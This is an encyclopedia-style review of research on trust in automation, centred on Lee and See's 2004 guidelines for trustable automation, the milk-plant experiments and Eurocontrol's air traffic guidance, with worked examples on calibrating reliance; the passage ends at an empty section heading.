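# Design guidelines for trustable automation: showing performance, process and purpose

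## How performance, process and purpose became the bases of trust in automation, 1985 to 2004

Design guidelines for trustable automation are advice to engineers on what operators should be able to see and learn about a machine, so that they rely on it when it works well and step in when it does not. The guidelines belong to human factors, a field between psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines. In this field, automation means technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, such as an autopilot or the controller of a single pump.

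In *Trust in automation* (2004), John D. Lee and Katrina A. See reviewed research on trust in fields ranging from organisational studies to neurology and used it to draw up a list of design guidelines. They assumed that design errors, maintenance problems and unforeseen conditions make completely reliable automation impossible. They therefore distinguished trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from trustable automation, which lets people judge when to rely on it. A very capable controller is trustworthy but not trustable if its algorithms are so complex that its operators can't tell when it will fail.

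Lee and See opened with two opposite failures. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground. In paper mills that the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff described in 1988, some operators rejected the automatic controllers, which undermined their potential benefit. Zuboff also recorded what industrial plant operators lost through computerisation. One operator, who had judged the boiler by its sound and the fire by its colour, told her, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells."

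Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the two kinds of failure in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, as the ship's crew did. Disuse is rejecting automation that would help, as the mill operators did. With appropriate reliance, the operator follows the system when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. A design that only increased trust might have helped in the mills, but it would have made matters worse on the ship.

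### Trust, reliance and the match with capability

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of using the automation or following its advice. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition was the most widely used at the time, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. Some researchers equated trust with the risky act itself. Lee and See resolved these differences with a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

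A researcher who inferred trust from use alone would misread some operators' behavior. An operator can trust a controller and still leave it off, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Operators also sometimes let a plant run badly on purpose to learn how the controller behaves.

Lee and See described how appropriate a person's trust is in terms of calibration and resolution. Calibration is how well the trust matches the automation's capability. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

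Trust can be well calibrated on average but have poor resolution. Suppose an automatic pump controller holds the right flow in 95 of 100 trials when the supply of liquid is steady and in 55 of 100 when it fluctuates, and both conditions are equally common. Its average is 75. An operator who expects 77 successes with a steady supply and 73 with a fluctuating one also averages 75, so her calibration over the whole run is good. Her resolution is poor because her trust differs by only 4 points between the two conditions, while the controller's capability differs by 40. She undertrusts the controller by 18 points when the supply is steady and overtrusts it by 18 points when the supply fluctuates, and this overtrust may ruin a batch.

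The remaining term, specificity, is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the automation or a particular moment. An operator whose trust has high functional specificity can trust one mode of a controller and doubt another, while an operator with low functional specificity has a single opinion of the whole system. With high temporal specificity, trust follows the automation's capability from moment to moment, including changes caused by surroundings such as bad weather. The operator in the example needs some temporal specificity because she has to notice when the supply begins to fluctuate and lower her trust then.

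### Three bases, taken from trust between people

Researchers next asked what people base their trust on, and looked for the answer in human relationships. In 1985 John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna published a model of how trust grows between close partners. In it, people first base their trust on predictability, which is whether they can anticipate what their partner will do. Later they base it on dependability, a judgement about the partner as a person rather than about single acts. Finally they base it on faith, the confidence that the partner will go on caring in situations for which past experience offers no evidence.

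Bonnie Muir applied this model to machines. According to Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Muir combined it with the sociologist Bernard Barber's account of trust as a set of expectations: that the natural and social order will persist, that others will be technically competent, and that they will honour their duties. For a machine, predictability meant the consistency of its actions, dependability meant how far operators can rely on the machine as a whole, and faith meant the expectation that it will perform in future situations beyond what it has so far demonstrated. Muir expected trust in an unfamiliar machine to develop through these stages in the same order as trust in a partner. In a 1987 paper, she applied the idea to decision aids, systems that help a person choose, and advised designers to calibrate the user's trust to the aid. Lee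 and See credit that paper as a source of their own notion of calibration.

Zuboff found a similar sequence among workers adapting to new technology. They began with trial and error, then came to understand how the equipment worked, and finally made a leap of faith. In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray named the bases of trust in automation performance, process and purpose, and later researchers have kept those names.

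Performance is what the automation does, and covers its current and past reliability, predictability and ability. Process is how it works, meaning the algorithms and operations that govern its behaviour. Purpose is why it exists, and covers the designer's intent and the intended range of use. For a pump controller, performance would be its record of keeping the flow on target, process would be the rule it uses to correct deviations, and purpose would be the range of flows an engineer built it to handle.

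| Basis | Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) | Zuboff (1988) | Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Predictability | Trial-and-error experience | Ability |
| Process | Dependability | Understanding | Integrity |
| Purpose | Faith | Leap of faith | Benevolence |

Lee and See sorted the terms of 14 earlier studies under the three headings, but the fit is looser than it looks in a short table. Five of the studies have no entry under process. Lee and See define predictability as part of performance, yet they list it under process for a study from 1967. The headings are useful for grouping information, but they are hardly a discovery about the structure of trust.

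Purpose is harder to apply to automation, because between people it covers loyalty, goodwill and shared values, which a pump controller does not have. Lee and See reply that automation still embodies its designers' intentions. An operator can therefore trust it on the basis of purpose only if someone has communicated those intentions, whereas anyone who watches the automation can see how it performs.

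### Experiments with a simulated milk plant

Much of the early evidence comes from one laboratory task, a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises milk. In the version that Jieun Lee later reprogrammed, raw milk flows from a vat through a heater to a three-way valve. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius passes into the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the start. The operator adjusts flow and temperature to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment controlled two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual.

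The experimenters introduced faults and asked the operators to rate their trust on a ten-point scale. Trust fell when faults appeared. After a transient fault, it recovered over several trials, though not to its earlier level. When a fault persisted, trust declined until the operators understood the fault and had learned to work around it, then began to rise again even though the plant had not improved. The operators' trust also showed a fair degree of functional specificity, in that a fault in one automatic controller did not lower their trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

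Lee and Moray described the course of trust with a time-series model, which *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives in this form:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Trust}(t) = {} & \phi_1\,\text{Trust}(t-1) + A_1\,\text{Performance}(t) + A_1\phi_2\,\text{Performance}(t-1) \\
& + A_2\,\text{Fault}(t) + A_2\phi_3\,\text{Fault}(t-1) + a(t)
\end{aligned}
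$$

*t* is the trial number, and performance is the plant's output. The coefficient φ₁ is the share of earlier trust that carries over to the next trial. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, φ₂ and φ₃ adjust those weights for the previous trial, and a(t) is a random remainder. If φ₁ were 0.6 and a fault lowered trust by 3 points, trust would still be 1.8 points lower one trial later and about 1.1 points lower after two, ignoring the adjustments for the previous trial. Trust therefore has inertia, and the larger φ₁ is, the longer an operator keeps trusting or distrusting a controller whose condition has already changed, which amounts to low temporal specificity.

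The operators also rated the three bases separately. Lee and See report that changes in the plant's performance explained more of the variation in the performance rating than in the process or purpose ratings. The presence or absence of a fault influenced the process rating most. (Their sentence compares process with "the process or purpose dimensions", where "process" must be a slip for "performance".) This pattern makes sense because a drop in output shows an operator that results are worse, while a fault suggests that something inside the mechanism is no longer working as it should.

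The experiment supports only the modest claim that people can tell the bases of trust apart and that different events affect different bases. Participants gave their ratings on scales that the researchers had drawn from their theory, so the ratings could not have revealed a fourth basis. The instructions also told participants to assess the plant's performance by its predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* includes the objection that such wording may push people to tie their trust to performance and disregard everything else.

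In 1994 Lee and Moray moved from studying trust to studying how operators used automation, and added operators' confidence in their own manual control. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended to run the plant by hand, and those with low self-confidence tended to use the automatic controller. John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, covers four experiments with the plant. It reports that a time-series model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. This result does not reflect trust alone, because the model also included self-confidence and a term for each operator's individual bias, which a later experiment in the dissertation linked to general attitudes towards automation. Two people who see the same record of performance can reasonably choose differently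 if one of them is much better at the manual task.

### Early faith, against the expected order

In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) tested Muir's prediction about stages. Participants ran a semi-automatic version of the milk plant and filled in questionnaires after each session. The researchers then looked for the rating that best predicted overall trust at each point in the operators' experience. If trust in machines grew like trust in a partner, predictability should have been the best predictor at the start and faith at the end. Instead, faith predicted trust best at first, followed by dependability and then predictability.

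Lee and See attribute the reversal to the information the operators had. The operators initially had high trust in the automation because a written description had conveyed its purpose. People getting to know each other can usually observe some behaviour before they can judge motives, whereas a new operator often has a manual but no record of performance. Lee and See concluded that performance, process and purpose are kinds of information at different levels of abstraction rather than stages, and that trust develops from whichever of them is available.

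Later attempts to repeat the finding have weakened it. Jieun Lee rebuilt the task, ran it with 12 male students, a larger group than the original, and found that dependability was generally the best predictor throughout. The atlas from FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, lists one replication of *Trust in automation. Part II*, by Lee and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed. The result led Long, Lee and colleagues (2020) to call for further replications in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*. Jieun Lee suggests that people's familiarity with automation has changed since the 1980s, which is possible, but groups this small could also produce different orders by chance. It is therefore not safe to assume that faith generally comes first. These results weaken Lee and See's reading less than the finding that prompted it, because their reading never required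 a fixed order, only that early trust depends on what people have been told or shown.

In the same paper, Muir and Moray also found that trust depended more on the automation's worst behaviour than on its average behaviour. A small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error, because operators could find a way to compensate for the constant error. Operators used the automation when they trusted it, did the work by hand when they distrusted it, and monitored it less the more they trusted it.

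### Inferences between the bases

People use one of the three kinds of information to infer the others. An operator who sees a pump overshoot after every change in supply may infer that its control rule reacts slowly, and then that the designer meant it for steady conditions. Someone who already knows the designer's intention can guess how the rule works and expect an overshoot before seeing one. Lee and See argue that a design that makes such inferences easy should lead to more appropriate trust.

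In Jieun Lee's last experiment, dependability was again the best predictor of trust for most of the interaction, but faith became the best predictor when participants had understood the mechanism of all the subsystems. This gives a little support to the idea that understanding the automation's process may help operators trust it in situations they have not yet met.

Lee and See distinguish two ways these inferences can also fail. Trust suffers from poor correspondence when what people infer does not match what they observe, and from poor coherence when the bases contradict each other. As an example, they cite management research in which trust fell particularly sharply when managers' actions contradicted their declared intentions. The equivalent for automation would be a controller that fails whenever the supply fluctuates, although its manual promises that it works in all conditions.

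Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several bases and can collapse quickly when it rests on only one. Lee and See use this to explain why trust in automation looks robust in some studies and fragile in others. But the underlying findings are about trust between people. Applying them to machines is plausible, but at the time it was mostly an extrapolation.

### How distrust and overtrust sustain themselves

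Lee and See describe a closed loop in which trust affects how much people rely on automation, and reliance determines what they see of it. Operators who distrust a controller leave it off. While it is off, they learn little about what it can do, so their trust has no chance to grow, even if an engineer has since repaired the fault that caused their distrust.

The strength of the feedback loop between trust and reliance depends on the type of automation. When a system highlights possible targets on a screen, a user who ignores its cues can still see them and compare them with the raw picture. A pump controller can be observed only while it is running the pump. Lee and See suggest that this is one reason trust did not fully recover in the 1992 experiment after reliability improved.

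Small initial differences in trust can then grow large. An operator who is slightly more inclined to trust the controller engages it, sees it work and trusts it more, while another with almost the same inclination chooses manual control and his trust declines. In a related finding, Jean Fox and Deborah Boehm-Davis reported in 1998 that when reliability was low at first, trust and reliance stayed lower even after reliability had improved. This makes the first hours of use especially important for designers to get right.

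In the fourth experiment of John Lee's dissertation, however, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Close monitoring could correct unjustified distrust, but operators can monitor a pump controller only while it is running, not after they have switched to manual control.

The loop can also lead to misuse. Operators who trust a system check it less, so they notice fewer of its faults, and their trust keeps rising. In experiments by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993, people were worse at detecting automation failures when the automation was highly reliable and they had other duties. Repeat studies with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults had the same result. In an earlier study, people whose only task was to monitor the automation caught almost every failure. In a simulated flight task, participants who took over engine monitoring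 by hand for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting failures afterwards.

Moray objected in 2003 that infrequent checking is not necessarily a sign of excessive trust. Checking takes time from other work, and if a system seldom fails, the best policy may be to check it seldom and accept an occasional miss. So a researcher cannot call an operator complacent from the number of glances alone. The researcher also needs to know how often the system fails and how serious a missed failure would be, and the operator needs the same knowledge to decide how often to check. Operators cannot get it from a controller that is switched off or that nobody watches. Lee and See therefore looked to displays and training to provide the missing evidence, and recommended what these should convey about performance, process and purpose.

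## The recommendations of 2004, one by one

Lee and See put seven recommendations under the heading "Make automation trustable". They saw two ways of conveying to operators what a machine can do: simplify its algorithms, or show more clearly how they work. Slightly shortened, the list runs:

1. Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust.
2. Show the automation's past performance.
3. Show its process and algorithms through intermediate results that operators can understand.
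4. Simplify its algorithms and operation.
5. Show its purpose, design basis and range of applications, and relate them to the users' goals.
6. Train operators on its expected reliability, on the mechanisms behind its behaviour and on its intended use.
7. Evaluate human-like features carefully, for example speech that turns the automation into a conversational partner.

Lee and See called their 2004 design guidance "tentative". They derived it from their model of how trust develops, and the experiments behind it mostly tested something narrower than the advice. Two shorter lists cover the situations in which people use automation and the organisations and cultures they work in.

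### Appropriate trust, not greater trust

The first recommendation sets the aim of the other six. A designer who accepts it judges a display by whether operators' reliance becomes more appropriate, not by whether they report more trust after seeing it. The error to prevent is overtrust in a machine that merely looks competent.

Lee and See had good evidence that appearance affects trust. In an online survey of more than 1,400 people, Fogg and colleagues found in 2001 that a website's credibility depended heavily on its "real-world feel", which included a physical address and photographs of the organisation. A research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author and less trustworthy with an informal one. Operators of automation respond similarly. When Yeh and Wickens made the images in a target-detection task more realistic, people trusted and relied on the automatic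 cues more. Ockerman found in 1999 that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly if it came with detailed pictures.

Designers can also make good use of this sensitivity. When Montgomery and Sorkin varied the brightness of several sources of information according to each source's reliability, participants gave more weight to the reliable ones. On a pump controller's panel, a reading could dim as its sensor becomes less reliable. Brightness helps because it changes with reliability, whereas a photograph looks the same whether or not the system works.

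### Past performance

To follow the second recommendation, the pump controller's panel might show that the flow stayed on target in 188 of the last 200 batches and list the 12 failures by date. Without such a record, operators judge the controller from the runs they remember or from what they expected beforehand. Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2002 that people who at first expect an aid to be perfect may stop using it once they find that it makes mistakes. Operators who saw the 12 failures on their first day would be less surprised by the next one.

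A record could also reveal errors too small to attract attention. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a literature review for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management (ATM) organisation, describes Moffa and Stokes's study of a medical decision aid. The medical staff doubted the aid only when discrepancies were large, so Moffa and Stokes warned that minor errors could gradually lower the quality of diagnosis.

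An operator needs to know both the automation's record and how well she would do by hand. Liu, Fuld and Wickens showed in 1993 that people compare the two poorly. Their participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Lee and See's list does not mention the operator's own record, but a designer could easily show it next to the automation's.

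The wording of the record may also affect trust. People assess a risk differently when they read frequency counts and specific instances than when they read percentages without context. "12 failures in 200 batches" and "94 percent reliable" describe the same pump controller but may produce different levels of trust. Lee and See thought this likely but had no direct evidence for it.

Lee and See also could not tell designers how reliable automation must be for operators to trust it. Several researchers had found that trust drops steeply below a certain level of reliability, but their estimates of that level were 90, 70 and 60 percent. Lee and See concluded that no single figure exists, since trust also depends on when failures happen, how serious their consequences are and whether operators expected them.

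### Process, shown or simplified

Intermediate results are the values a machine computes before it acts. A pump controller could display the flow it measures, the flow it predicts for the next minute and the correction it is about to make. If the flow sensor sticks, the operator sees a constant reading while the tank level falls, and she can step in before the batch is lost. The display can also keep her from distrusting a controller that is working properly. A controller that slows the pump ahead of an expected change in supply may look broken to someone who cannot see the prediction. Rasmussen and colleagues pointed out in 1994 that a gap between what operators expect and what automation does can undermine trust even when the automation performs well.

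In the same year Riley reported that people rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. This supports the third recommendation indirectly, because Riley's participants did not have to discover the fault from a display. Simpson's studies of naval command systems, which Kelly and colleagues summarise, support it more directly. Simpson's system included explanations of its decision model and how it handled uncertainty. The explanations helped operators predict when the system would be right, and the operators neither trusted it blindly nor questioned every decision.

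The condition that operators must be able to understand the results is easy to underestimate. Entin and colleagues found that the amount of supporting information has to fit the time available for the decision. An operator with ten seconds to act cannot use forty intermediate values, though they may help an engineer who investigates a fault the next day. The choice between words and pictures may matter less. In *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, a dissertation at North Carolina State University, Oduor presented a decision aid's algorithm as either text or a diagram and found a direct effect on reported trust in both formats. This effect does not by itself show that trust became more accurate.

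The fourth recommendation, simplifying the algorithm, addresses the same problem by making the machine easier to predict. The designer might remove modes that operators confuse, or replace several interacting control rules with one. This recommendation had the least evidence. Muir and Moray found that a small unpredictable fault damaged trust more than a large constant error, which suggests that predictability is valuable, and simple machines are usually more predictable. But Lee and See cited no experiment that compared a simple and a complex version of the same automation.

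### Purpose, design basis and range

A machine's design basis is the set of conditions and assumptions its engineers worked from. A notice on the pump controller could read: "Holds flows between 20 and 60 litres a minute. Assumes a steady supply." The notice should relate to the operators' goals, so it might add that the engineers tuned the controller to avoid burnt milk, not to maximise output. An operator who wants to catch up after a delay then knows that the controller will not help her. This information should keep operators from trusting the controller in conditions its engineers never considered because it has worked well in others.

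Lee and See's evidence shows that a stated purpose influences trust, but not that it limits trust. The evidence includes the early faith of the milk plant operators and Nass and Moon's report that people judged the programmes on a specialist television set, such as one that carried only news, to be better than those on a general set. In both cases a statement of purpose raised trust before any experience. A designer who describes only what the machine is for may therefore produce overtrust. The recommendation guards against this by including the range of applications.

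### Training on reliability, mechanisms and use

The sixth recommendation covers the same three topics, performance, process and purpose, in operator training. Operators would learn how often the pump controller fails, why it fails when the supply fluctuates and which jobs its engineers meant it for. In an exercise, the instructor could describe a situation, ask the operators whether the controller will handle it and then run the simulation. This training should keep operators from deciding that the machine is worthless after its first failure or perfect after a month without one.

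The experiments on this point were more direct than those on displays. Wickens and colleagues studied pilots whose displays included only partly reliable predictions about aircraft. Pilots who knew the predictions were imperfect calibrated their trust better and divided their attention appropriately between the predictions and the raw data. Kelly and colleagues report that Dzindolet's group told university students the conditions under which a target-identification aid was likely to make errors, and that the students' performance improved. The students learned more than the pilots did, because knowing only that an aid sometimes fails does not help anyone decide which advice to reject.

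### Speech and other human-like features

The last item on the list is a warning about computers that act as conversational partners. Cassell and Bickmore had suggested in 2000 that such a computer will induce trust because it offers the social cues of face-to-face conversation. Lee and See replied that it may lead people to attribute human characteristics to it and so expect it to do things it cannot, a concern that chatbots later made more pressing.

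They could cite several effects of speech and wording that were unrelated to accuracy. People trusted a system more when it used synthetic speech throughout than when it mixed synthetic and human voices. Computers that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users, while "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive ones. People may also obey a command where they would not act on information. "Close valve 3" and "Pressure in line 3 is rising" could be based on the same sensor reading, but an operator who hears the command may not check the sensor.

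Lee and See did not advise against speech, and even thought that making a voice sound more or less synthetic might help calibrate trust, much as degrading an image can lower it. Nobody had tried this. A designer who follows the recommendation would test the voice before installing it by comparing how often operators accept wrong advice with and without it.

### Why one reliability figure is not enough

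Lee and See's second list, headed "Relate context to capability of the automation", supplements the main one. It covers machines whose reliability varies with conditions, like the pump controller with a fluctuating supply.

Suppose a harbour operator must decide whether a camera picture shows a small boat, and a decision aid offers its own answer. In 80 of 100 cases the air is clear, and the aid is right 95 percent of the time. In the other 20 it is foggy, and the aid is right 70 percent of the time. The operator working alone is right 80 percent of the time in either condition.

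| Who decides | Correct in 80 clear cases | Correct in 20 foggy cases | Correct in all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Aid, always followed | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Aid in clear air, operator in fog | 76 | 16 | 92 |

If the screen shows only that the aid is right in 90 percent of cases, the operator should follow it every time, because she is right in only 80 percent. But that average comes mostly from clear cases. In fog, the aid is right only 70 percent of the time, while she is still right 80 percent of the time. If she has both figures for the aid and can see the weather, she can rely on her own judgment in fog and follow the aid otherwise. She then makes 8 errors per 100 cases instead of 10, which is better than either she or the aid could do alone.

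General caution is no substitute for this knowledge. An operator who reasons that the aid is wrong in one case out of ten, and so overrides it in one randomly chosen case out of ten, gets 89 percent right, which is worse than always following the aid. The single figure also goes out of date when the weather changes. If half the cases are foggy in winter, the aid's overall score falls to 82.5 percent, and the 90 percent shown on the screen is no longer correct. The separate figures of 95 and 70 percent still hold, and an operator who uses them gets 87.5 percent right.

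The gain depends on recognising fog. If the operator misreads a share *e* of the clear cases as foggy and the same share of the foggy cases as clear, the number of correct decisions in 100 becomes

$$
0.8\,(95 - 15e) + 0.2\,(80 - 10e) = 92 - 14e .
$$

Once *e* exceeds one seventh, or about 14 percent, she would do better to always follow the aid. Lee and See therefore recommend that the display show how past performance depends on the situation, reveal the current context, and help operators classify it. For example, it could show a visibility reading beside the picture and mark the point where the aid becomes less accurate than an unaided person.

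Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, describes a similar case in which air traffic controllers in a simulation used an automated tool to look for conflicts between aircraft. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "Free Flight" scenarios, where some aircraft deviated from their flight plans. Lee and See cite earlier work by Masalonis (2000) in which training about such differences in reliability made trust in decision aids more appropriate. They also cite Bisantz and Seong's finding that failures from sabotage affected trust differently from hardware or software failures, so some displays may need to distinguish an enemy's interference from an ordinary breakdown.

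Two further recommendations are of a different kind. One is that evaluators should measure the calibration, resolution and specificity of trust, not just its average level. The other is that automation should have final authority over some time-critical decisions. When an operator has no time to judge the machine, no display will help her, so the designer has to decide beforehand whether the automation has final authority.

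Lee and See acknowledged that there was little research on how to build such displays. Ecological interface design, an established method, shows operators the physical and intentional constraints of the plant they control, such as which flows a given pressure allows. Apart from Furukawa and Inagaki, hardly anyone had tried to combine it with a display of what the automation can do within those constraints.

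### When a less capable system may serve better

Following the recommendation to simplify may reduce accuracy, because trustworthy automation sometimes needs very complex algorithms. Lee and See suggested that a simpler, less capable system could still be the better choice in some circumstances, but did not specify which.

In the harbour example, suppose that the aid's weak cases are a fifth of all pictures with nothing visible in common, rather than the foggy ones. The operator cannot tell when to take over, so she always follows the aid and gets 90 percent right. A simpler aid, which only compares the contrast of the picture with a fixed limit, is right in 94 percent of clear cases and 60 percent of foggy ones. On its own it would score 87.2 percent, less than the complex aid. But everyone can understand that it fails when contrast is low, so the operator takes over in fog, and together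 they score 91.2 percent.

The simple aid's advantage is narrow. If it were right in fewer than 92.5 percent of clear cases, the complex aid would again do better, even with an operator who follows it blindly. The complex aid would also do better, with 92 percent, if its designers found a way to mark its weak cases on the screen. The case for the simple aid therefore depends on how much accuracy is lost by simplifying, and on whether a display or a course could teach operators to recognise the complex aid's failures. Lee and See identified the second question as one for research.

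European trials of air traffic tools had already shown that a capable but opaque tool can deliver less than expected. Kelly and colleagues describe a trial from the research programme PHARE in which a planning tool sometimes led one controller to plan for an aircraft to climb safely in front of another. The colleague who had to carry out the plan did not trust it and watched the aircraft closely, expecting them to come too near each other. The evaluators partly blamed mistrust of the tools for the trial's failure to show the expected gain in traffic capacity. After a later PHARE trial, evaluators recommended limiting automation to what controllers can trust without doubt. This settles the trade-off entirely in favour of the simpler system, and it goes too far because no tool could meet that standard if completely reliable automation is impossible, as Lee and See assume.

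Explanations may not close the gap by themselves. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for air traffic research, tested AI tools with explanations in its TAPAS project, using real-time simulations with expert air traffic controllers. It concluded that trust matters more to the operator than explanations do, although some explanations may help. This finding concerns what operators value, not what would make their reliance more accurate. Still, designers who use explanations to make up for a system's complexity should not assume that busy operators will want to read them.

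### Gossip, indirect experience and culture

Lee and See's third list starts from the observation that operators often have an opinion of a machine before they use it, because they have heard about it from colleagues or know a similar one from another job. If that opinion keeps them from switching the machine on, an accurate display may not correct it.

People usually respond more slowly to warnings after a series of false alarms. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, a rumour that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this slowing, even though the alarm system had not changed. Lee and See therefore recommend taking informal talk into account in training and retraining. An instructor could ask operators what they have heard about the pump controller, compare their answers with its record, and repeat the exercise after each software update, since stories about an old fault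 can persist after it has been repaired.

Trust also varies between groups of people for reasons that have little to do with the machine. Riley found in 1996 that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. Karvonen compared online customers in three countries and found that all of them trusted a simple design. Finns were the most wary of a complex one, and Icelanders the most trusting. A manufacturer that tests a display only on its own engineers or in one country may misjudge how others will use it.

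In a control room, several people may share responsibility for one machine. Each has to judge both the automation and the colleagues who might take over manual control. Lee and See used the term meta trust for a person's trust that someone else's trust in the automation is appropriate. For example, an operator going off shift needs meta trust when she leaves a pump controller that may be unreliable to a colleague who never checks it. Lee and See had no research on meta trust to draw on, and they said they had extrapolated the whole third list, mainly from studies of organisations and of trust between people.

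### Eurocontrol's guidelines for air traffic control

Eurocontrol had published its own guidance a year earlier, in three documents dated May 2003 from its SHAPE project (Solutions for Human-Automation Partnerships in European ATM). The documents were the literature review, a volume on measurement, and a list of 22 principles and seven recommendations. Kelly (2003), in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, drew the principles from the literature, simulations and visits to control centres in Rome, Malmö and Stockholm, and described them as based more on practical experience than on academic study.

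The two sets of guidelines agree on the main point. Kelly writes that training should not make air traffic controllers trust a system uncritically, and that it should sometimes make them distrust it. He also wants them to learn why and under what conditions a tool makes errors. His example is the short-term conflict alert, which warns that two aircraft are about to come too close. It produces false alarms and nuisance alerts, which are technically correct but useless because the situation is already under control. Controllers know this and still want to keep the alert. Kelly and colleagues conclude that people will trust an imperfect tool if they understand its limitations and can see its benefits.

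Kelly does not always keep to this aim. In the principle on missed conflicts, he tells developers to consider a system's constraints carefully to "instil maximum trust", which contradicts his earlier demand for neither too much trust nor too little. But the same principle also gives advice missing from Lee and See's list. A more sensitive detector misses fewer conflicts but raises more false alarms, and both kinds of error reduce trust. From experience with the conflict alert, Kelly suggests that a false-alarm rate of a few percent is acceptable, provided the system never misses a real close conflict. This is consistent with a small 1998 simulation by Masalonis and colleagues, in which trust was lower after the aid missed a conflict than after it gave a false alarm.

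The larger difference is that Lee and See mostly advise on what to display, while Kelly mostly advises on how to introduce a system: whom to involve, in what order to train and how long to allow. In Rome, 20 percent of the air traffic controllers were involved in the development, and training and transition took eight months. Staff first used the new system at night, when there was little traffic. Kelly also recommends simulator sessions that include faults and emergencies, free periods for playing with the system, and training in shadow mode, in which controllers watch the new tools work on real traffic before the tools go into operation.

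Shadow mode lets operators see how a machine performs without relying on it. This can break the loop in which distrust keeps the machine switched off, a problem that Lee and See's list does not solve. Kelly's preference for air traffic controllers as trainers uses informal influence, since he expects controllers to believe their colleagues more readily than they believe the developers. This works only if the trainers' own trust is appropriate, because enthusiasts could spread overtrust just as effectively.

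Kelly also says that if air traffic controllers don't understand a tool because its interface is poor, the developers have to fix the interface rather than compensate with training. Lee and See list both displays and training without saying which should come first. Kelly's order is sensible because an operator may forget a lesson but can consult a good display when making a decision.

For evaluation, Eurocontrol's *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003) introduced the SHAPE ATM Trust Index, a measure of air traffic controllers' trust in computer tools. It can reveal a loss of trust early in development. To judge whether the trust is appropriate, evaluators also need to know how well the tool performed.

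Experiments had shown trust varying by degrees, but Kelly and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that air traffic controllers treat it as all or nothing, using a tool only if their confidence in it is above a certain level. If this is right, a display that moves an operator's estimate from 85 to 90 percent will often not change whether she uses the tool. Separate figures for separate situations could still change her decision, because they may fall on opposite sides of her limit. The harbour aid's figures, 95 percent in clear air and 70 percent in fog, would do so for someone who demands at least 80 percent.

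## First experiments with reliability displays, process displays and training, 2000 to 2012

Lee and See took much of their evidence from experiments on other questions. In the years around their review, several research teams tested parts of their advice more directly. The teams gave some operators information about an imperfect machine, withheld it from others and compared how the two groups relied on the machine. Most of the tasks came from aviation, the army and driving, where mistaken reliance can kill people.

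### Reasons for an aid's errors

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army post, and reported whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer, which was sometimes wrong.

At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, an attitude that leads to disuse. They did not develop this distrust if the experimenters explained why the aid might err, but the explanation increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted.

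Three years later, a paper on a cruise-control display cited the same studies more favourably. It reported that the students relied on the aid more appropriately when they knew why it could fail, and also when they got continuous feedback on its performance. Both accounts can be right, because the effect of an explanation depends on how accurate the aid is. Suppose a student working alone is wrong on 20 of 100 slides, and an explanation persuades her to follow the aid on 30 more slides than before. If the aid is wrong on 10 percent of slides, she makes 3 fewer errors, and an experiment with only that aid would find that the explanation helped. If the aid is wrong on 40 percent, she makes 6 more errors.

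An explanation is safer if it helps the operator judge when the aid is likely to be wrong. If she reads that "the aid takes shadows with a human outline for soldiers", she can look for such shadows before she accepts an alarm, which can improve the resolution of her trust. "The aid has trouble with some pictures" merely excuses the errors and gives her nothing to look for, so it can only raise her level of trust. Lee and See recommend revealing a machine's process without making this distinction, although their demand for appropriate rather than greater trust implies it.

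### A combat aid with disclosed reliability

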